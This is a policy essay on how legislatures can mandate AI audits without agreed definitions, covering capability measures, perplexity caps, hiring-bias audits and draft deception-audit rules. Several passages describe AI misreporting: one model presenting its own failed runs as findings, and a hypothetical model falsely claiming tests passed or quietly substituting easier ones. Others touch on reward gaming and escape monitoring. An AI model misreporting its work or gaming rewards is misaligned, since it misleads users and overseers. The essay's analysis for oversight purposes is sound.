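Even for ordinary abilities, a tester's choice of measure can decide which of two models looks better. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch's own work, with the results graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and neither model completed any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

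*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes an earlier round, explains that graders check a model's output against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the requirements, and a person would still have to revise or reject it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

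A benchmark with a single correct answer per question would probably not have caught that mistake. Hong and colleagues argue that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. Hand grading has better content validity for this kind of work, but it is slow and depends on the graders' judgment. It is also specific to one organization, since Epoch's requirements for a chart may not suit a bank or a hospital.

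The set of tasks changes too. Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. If a model scores 100% on one task and averages 65% on five others, dropping the first task lowers its overall average from 71% to 65%. Dropping easy tasks makes sense for researchers who want to know what models still can't do, but a law that used the average as a threshold would have to keep the tasks fixed.

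Part of the disagreement comes from combining different abilities into one number. For the previous pair of models, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so someone who cared mostly about software would rank Fable 5.1 first.

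*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and law. This is the reverse of the result from Epoch's hand grading. But the model did badly at software engineering in the same paper, which fits Lee's result for its predecessor. The measures agree more about a single ability than about "capability" in general, so a lawmaker who wants consistent audits should specify which ability to measure.

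### Perplexity as a limit

The leading developers are now arguing over a single measure for limiting how capable any model should be allowed to become. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached an agreed milestone.

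Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. In later training, mostly reinforcement learning, it learns to produce outputs that get high scores, for example by solving problems. Perplexity concerns only the first stage. For each token in a test text, the tester notes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* is called the loss, and

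perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

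The proposal is attractive partly because a tester can calculate perplexity automatically, without graders or invented scenarios, and the same model always gets the same score on the same text. It also improves on the thresholds in current laws. Illinois's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but a developer that finds a more efficient method can build an equally strong model with fewer. Perplexity, unlike the operation count, would reflect that improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on.

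Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from later training, which loss doesn't measure.

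Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had already warned that AI laws assumed progress came from larger pretraining runs while companies were turning to other methods. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so perplexity would have been a poor guide to OpenAI's progress before that model and a better one since.

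In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast capability rises among downloadable models with the same perplexity. It rose 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly because a cap would give companies a reason to put more effort into improving their models in other ways.

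That incentive is Kaplan's second objection, which concerns what Jacobs and Wallach call consequential validity. Developers facing a cap on pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Rewarding a model for high scores can teach it to get them in ways its developers never wanted. A measure that worked well could therefore make matters worse once it became a limit. The size of this effect is uncertain because companies are already expanding reinforcement learning without a cap.

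Losses are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one does not mean the same as 0.8 at the other. Testers could instead use a shared text that an outside body kept secret, since a model that had seen the text in training would predict it too well. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token even on identical text. Testers could correct for that by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Neither of OpenAI's two essays on the proposal names an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief, whereas Kaplan's reply suggests evaluators who work inside the companies.

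Even with a perfectly comparable score, a regulator would not know what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A regulator who set the first limit at 0.70 would be guessing which dangers arise above and below it. Pachocki's plan partly allows for this by including other measurements, but those would have to be tests of abilities and tendencies, with the weaknesses such tests already have.

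## Ways to write a mandate without an agreed definition

A legislature can still get something useful from an audit of an undefined property if the drafters decide who will supply the definition and what applies until then. There are at least seven ways to do this. Two studies of New York's law also end with recommendations for future legislators, ten from Gerchick and colleagues and four from Groves and colleagues.

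### Make every firm file

A legislature can end null compliance by requiring a filing from every firm in a class that outsiders can identify, such as employers with at least 100 workers in the city. Each firm would file an audit, a statement that it uses no automated hiring tool, or an explanation of why the law does not cover its tool. Failing to file would then be a violation regardless of what software the firm used.

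Suppose New York had required each of the 267 local employers that the Cornell students searched to file either an audit or a claim of exemption. Suppose also that 14 filed audits, 203 claimed an exemption and 50 filed nothing. All 50 would be in breach. DCWP could then inspect a random 40 of the 203. If ten of those 40 were not exempt, DCWP could estimate that roughly 25 to 80 of the 203 had claimed an exemption wrongly.

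Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. The agency would keep every audit, including old ones, on one public web page. Groves and colleagues also want a regulator to host the audits. But both registers would contain only audits. A firm that considered itself exempt would be missing and nobody could tell why, so the register has to include exemption claims too.

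Illinois's register of large frontier developers has the same gap, because a company files nothing if it thinks it used too little computing power to qualify. The state could close the gap by requiring a statement from every AI company above the revenue threshold.

Britain has used a register like this for pay. Since 2017, employers with at least 250 employees have had to report the gap between men's and women's pay, and the government publishes the figures on one website. Coverage depends only on headcount, and in 2018 the equality regulator announced that every employer it had identified as covered had reported. But a pay gap is much easier to define than bias, and a register only shows who has filed. It would also burden many firms that have no hiring software, because they would have to fill in a form saying so.

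### Set a measure and a date for changing it

If nobody can agree on the right measure, a legislature can adopt an imperfect one and set a date for reconsidering it. The date matters because measures tend to stay in use after the reasons for choosing them no longer apply. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978, but in nine of the interviews by Groves and colleagues, auditors called it a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients. Critics explained what was wrong with DCWP's median formula before it took effect, but the agency had no deadline for revisiting the formula and has not changed it in more than three years.

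California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies a mild version of this remedy by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (California Governor's Office, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that recommendations may be enough in California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. But Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree on the change. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency change which models the law covers and what developers must report.

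Drafters also have to decide what happens if the date passes and nobody has acted. If the measure lapses, companies that dislike it can get rid of it by delaying its replacement, but if it continues, the date has little effect. A reasonable compromise is to keep the measure in force but require the regulator to publish an evaluation and either replace the measure or justify keeping it.

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that DCWP's switch from the average to the median caused delays and extra work. Changing a measure also makes earlier and later results hard to compare, although auditors could reduce that problem by reporting both measures for a year.

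### Report several measures and where they disagree

When definitions conflict, a law can require auditors to report results under more than one. The auditor of a hiring tool might publish the impact ratio at the median, at the employer's cut-off and across the whole range of scores. If all three ratios are above 0.8, the choice between them doesn't matter much for that tool. If they differ, the auditor has to explain why, which shows readers what the conclusion depends on.

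Gerchick and colleagues recommend measures at all points in the range of scores, along with bounds that show how far missing data could change each result. They also want auditors to examine more characteristics, such as disability, pregnancy and age. Each of these requests is sensible, but together they produce a lot of small groups. DCWP's tables have 14 combinations of sex and race. Adding whether an applicant is over 40 and whether they have a disability gives

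14 × 2 × 2 = 56 combinations

The average combination would contain 1.8% of applicants, or 18 out of 1,000, and New York lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group below 2%. Auditors could instead report age and disability separately, which adds only four ratios, but they might then miss a tool that does badly only for, say, older Black women.

An auditor who could choose among measures might publish only those with favorable results, so the law should set the list of measures before anyone sees the data. Employers can still quote whichever number suits them.

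### Let a standards body write the definition

Legislators often leave technical definitions to a specialist body, and accounting is the most successful precedent. In 1933 and 1934 Congress made audited accounts a condition of selling shares to the American public, although accountants had no agreed code of principles. The new Securities and Exchange Commission could have written one, but in 1938 it decided to accept principles that had "substantial authoritative support", which in practice mostly meant support among accountants. A committee of accountants began issuing bulletins the next year. Its eventual successor, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, was set up in 1973 and took until 2014 to issue a single general standard for revenue.

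So financial auditors worked for decades while other people were still settling what they were auditing. But they started with advantages that AI auditors lack. Merchants had kept double-entry books for centuries, and an auditor can count cash or ask a bank to confirm a balance.

The EU's AI Act shows how relying on standards organizations can delay a mandate. Hiring software that follows an official European standard will be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to finish these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Companies supply many of the experts on standards committees, and a company that dislikes a duty has little reason to hurry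 the committee if delay postpones the duty. A provisional measure that applied until the standard was ready would remove this incentive to delay.

The July version of California's SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits. The version Governor Newsom signed on September 9 drops the commission and requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Each applicant for designation will propose its own benchmarks and methods. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help the agency identify existing standards.

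The legislature also changed what auditors assess. An earlier version of the bill defined an audit as an assessment of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final version, an auditor assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law, so auditors mainly examine the company rather than its model. Companies don't have to hire a designated organization, but these organizations must summarize their standards and methods every year, which will at least let outsiders compare them.

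Defining a property and overseeing its auditors are separate jobs, and American accounting gives them to separate bodies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of listed companies but does not decide what counts as revenue. Groves and colleagues recommend a similar board for AI auditors, and suggest an ombudsman to handle complaints. California has begun to set up such oversight with a companion law, AB 1405, which, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. Neither law makes anyone responsible for defining bias, deception or acceptable risk.

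### Make the developer argue its case

Where no validated test exists, a law can require the developer to explain why it thinks its system is safe and an auditor to check the explanation for flaws. In a safety case, the developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The main claim might be that a model in training cannot do serious damage outside its sandbox. The smaller claims might be that the sandbox has no internet access, that monitors would detect an escape attempt, and that staff could stop the model in time.

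An auditor can test each of these without a general definition of safety. Laying out the argument also shows how much has to go right. If a case depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is

0.95^5 = 77%

OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to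 use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI still decides how strong the argument in a safety case has to be.

Other industries have used safety cases for much longer, with mixed results. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. It has had no offshore disaster on that scale since, but it also changed the regulator and many of the rules, so the better record can't be attributed to safety cases alone.

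The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The safety case left more than 40% of the hazards marked as open, and an independent adviser did not stop this. An auditor could have raised the alarm just by counting the open hazards.

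AI developers will be tempted to make the same assumption about models they want to release, so an auditor needs to run their own tests as well as read the argument. Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026, in a framework quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Evaluators would get the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and could question staff. They would publish a review of whether the report was rigorous and its redactions were justified.

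### Bind only what two teams can reproduce

A legislature worried that auditors will reach different answers can require a regulator to test a proposed measure first. Two teams would apply the measure separately to the same systems, and it would become binding only if their results were close enough.

"Close enough" needs care. Suppose each team passes 90% of systems. Even if they passed systems at random, they would agree on

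0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of them. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If the two teams actually agreed on 90% of systems,

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

which is much less impressive than 90% sounds. A law that required 80% agreement would make a worthless measure binding.

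The expert teams from Anthropic and AISI that studied the Mythos models came close to testing this rule. They agreed on what the models had done but not on why the newer ones behaved better. The rule would let a count of violations become binding but not an explanation for the improvement, which seems right.

Two teams that use the same flawed test will make the same mistake, so their agreement does not make a measure valid. Under this rule, a developer that wants no binding measure also benefits when the teams disagree, so it should not choose or pay either team. Using two teams also doubles the cost of testing, and skilled testers are scarce. The regulator could limit that cost by using two teams while it tries out a measure and then only on a random sample of audits, much as Gujarat did with its pollution readings.

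### Attach a consequence to the result

Groves and colleagues want audits to lead to action, but an employer in New York can publish a very poor impact ratio and keep using the system. A legislature can change this by setting a minimum standard that a system must meet before anyone may use it, or by offering a safe harbour that legally protects companies whose systems pass.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that frontier AI laws need a minimum standard. It says SB 53 would let a company declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly committee. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wrote that the authorities should block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards. Under his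 proposal, outside testers would examine the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

The value of a minimum standard depends on the measure it uses. If New York required an impact ratio of 0.8, an employer with a poor tool might reach it most easily by adding points to some groups' scores or giving them a lower cut-off. Congress banned both practices in 1991 for employment tests when the adjustment is based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The employer would therefore have to find a better tool. Where groups differ in their qualifications, even a tool that measured those qualifications perfectly might not reach 0.8.

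A safe harbour would address a different problem by protecting New York's employers from some lawsuits, which would give them less reason to hide their audits. But people harmed by a bad system could lose their claim because the system had passed an inadequate test.

California's legislators steadily reduced the legal protection that certification or an audit would give developers. Suppose a certified model damages a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the developer. In an early version of SB 813, the certificate was an affirmative defense, so the developer could have defeated the claim by proving that the model was certified at the time. Under a later version, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the hospital showed otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

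While the measures are unsettled, the final version is the safest of the three for the hospital, but it gives developers the least reason to pay for a voluntary audit. Legislators could offer developers more protection, without protecting them too much, by limiting it to what the auditor tested. An audit of a model's defenses against cyber misuse might then help the developer in the hospital's case, but not in a case about a biological weapon.

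### Where the two sets of recommendations conflict

The two studies differ in emphasis partly because Gerchick and colleagues studied the published audits, while Groves and colleagues interviewed the auditors.

| Subject | Gerchick and colleagues' ten | Groves and colleagues' four |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A central repository; permanent copies of old audits; a standard, machine-readable format | A repository run by a regulator, as part of holding the industry accountable |
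| Measures | More protected groups; analysis of missing data; open data pooling and more realistic metrics | Clear and meaningful metrics and definitions |
| Auditors | Guidelines for an overall verdict | Standards for auditors, and a body to oversee them |
| Access | Deeper access to the system | Easier access to data for certified auditors, with legal protection |
| Responsibility | A published account of who in the company acts on the audit | Duties for vendors as well as employers |
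| Consequences | Actionable requirements and visible enforcement | Audits that lead to action and put job seekers first |

They differ most over whom to hold responsible. Groves and colleagues want to place duties on vendors, who often hold the data and are the only ones who can fix the tool. New York had trouble doing this because most vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. A vendor's audit would also naturally pool data from many customers, and Gerchick and colleagues found that pooling made it almost impossible to judge any one employer. A law could require the vendor to test the tool and hand over the records, and the employer to publish results for its own applicants at its own cut-off.

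Groves and colleagues' interviewees valued a single mandatory metric if it suited the purpose, while Gerchick and colleagues want several. A short, fixed list of metrics would mostly satisfy both, with one headline figure for job seekers and the rest for researchers.

Gerchick and colleagues want each audit to end in a verdict that ordinary readers can understand, reached under published guidelines. But they found an auditor that had "passed" tools even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they never saw it fail one. Until somebody writes the standards for auditors that Groves and colleagues recommend, requiring a verdict would mostly produce more passes of this kind.

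Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test through a remote connection that hides the model's internal parameters. Groves and colleagues would give access to certified auditors, which protects trade secrets but could shut out academics and journalists if certification is expensive. They also want legal protection for auditors who collect data without a company's permission, since American anti-hacking law may put them at risk.

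Gerchick and colleagues doubt that even all ten of their recommendations would be enough. They also acknowledge that many would be hard to carry out because policymakers would first have to agree on answers to open questions.

### Three ways to audit for deception

Illinois law already requires a developer to report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law does not define "deceptive techniques". Suppose a legislature wanted to go further and require an audit for deception.

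Suppose a model carries out 1,000 programming tasks and, in 40 of them, wrongly tells the user that its work passed the required tests. In 5 of those cases it never ran the tests, in 15 it ran easier ones without saying so, and in 20 it misread the results.

The simplest draft uses the bare word:

*Each developer shall have its frontier models independently audited for deception.*

An auditor who counts only the invented test runs will report a deception rate of 0.5%. One who adds the easier tests will report 2%, and one who counts every false report will report 4%. A fourth might ignore programming and examine whether the model flatters its users. All four would be auditing the model for deception, so the developer can ask each about its method and hire the first. A court could punish a developer that hired no auditor, but it would struggle to punish one for hiring a lenient auditor, because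 the statute gave no fair notice that the lenient definition was wrong.

A second draft fixes the test:

*The auditor shall give the model 1,000 programming tasks from the regulator's secret collection. The developer may not release the model if, in more than 10 of them, it reports passing tests that it did not run or that it replaced with easier ones.*

The model above would fail because it made 20 such reports. The auditor has little discretion, and a court needs to check only the number and whether the auditor followed the procedure. The developer can respond by training the model to report its tests honestly, which would be an improvement. But the draft gives the developer no reason to work on other kinds of deception, such as hiding actions from monitors.

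A model with a true rate of 1.5% would pass by luck about 12% of the time. If the developer could take the test three times with fresh tasks, its chance of passing at least once would be about 31%, so the law would have to limit retakes.

The third draft asks for a claim with evidence:

*Before releasing a model, the developer shall publish a claim about how often it misreports its own work, explain which kinds of false report it counted, and give its evidence. The auditor shall report whether the evidence supports the claim and what the claim leaves out.*

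The developer might claim that its model invents test runs in fewer than 1% of programming tasks. If the audit found five cases in 1,000, a careful auditor would ask for more data, because a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would do at least that well about 7% of the time. Ten cases in 2,000 would be convincing, because the same model would do that well only about 1% of the time. The auditor would also have to report that the claim leaves out the easier tests and the misread results, which bring the total to 4%.

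A court could penalize the developer if its own records showed a rate of 3% when it published the claim. But the court could do nothing about a vague but true claim, such as that the model "occasionally makes mistakes when reporting tests". The third draft therefore works only if the law also lists the behaviors that a claim must cover and requires a number for each.

The second and third drafts work better together. A fixed test suits behavior that testers can count, like invented test runs, and gives courts something definite to enforce. The claim can cover behavior that nobody yet knows how to test well, and the evidence developers publish for that claim would help a regulator write the next fixed test.

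### Whether to wait

Some lawmakers think it is too early to mandate these audits. Virginia has passed a law that only tells officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations would work, DLA Piper reports. The case for waiting is that a weak measure can become the industry's target for decades, as the four-fifths rule did, and a weak audit can be worse than none if a vendor cites it as proof that its software is free of bias. The EU set dates before it had standards and then had to propose moving the dates.

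Others reply that the measures will not mature by themselves. Without a mandate, auditors won't train staff because no client needs the work, and companies seldom hand over their data. Local Law 144 gave several firms a reason to start auditing hiring tools, and Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors behind the published reports. They turned those reports into an open data set, which anyone can now use to see what is wrong with the formula. In accounting, too, the mandate came before most of the standards.

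Anthropic has moved towards favoring early action. In 2024 it wanted to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it", and by June 2026 it wanted mandatory testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, also favors setting safeguards now and strengthening them with experience. Another OpenAI statement backed SB 813 and AB 1405. The companies' support warrants some caution because both would help shape any early rules, although they would also have to obey them.

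The case for acting early is weak at its last step, which assumes that data will lead to a better definition. New York got its auditors and its data, but it still has the 2023 formula. Experience improves a rule only if someone has the authority to change it and a deadline for deciding whether to.

Legislators can bring different parts of a law into force at different times. A register, independence rules, record-keeping, access for auditors and publication of results can start immediately, because they don't depend on how anyone defines bias or catastrophic risk. Bans, minimum scores and strong safe harbours need an agreed definition, so they should wait for a measure that separate teams can reproduce and that has some evidence of validity. Waiting is risky for the most dangerous models, so there is good reason to require safety cases for them in the meantime.

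Illinois has roughly followed this order. Its act sets no minimum score, and the first audits are not due until 2028. But the auditing standards the act relies on don't exist yet, and the state has about a year to find someone to write them.
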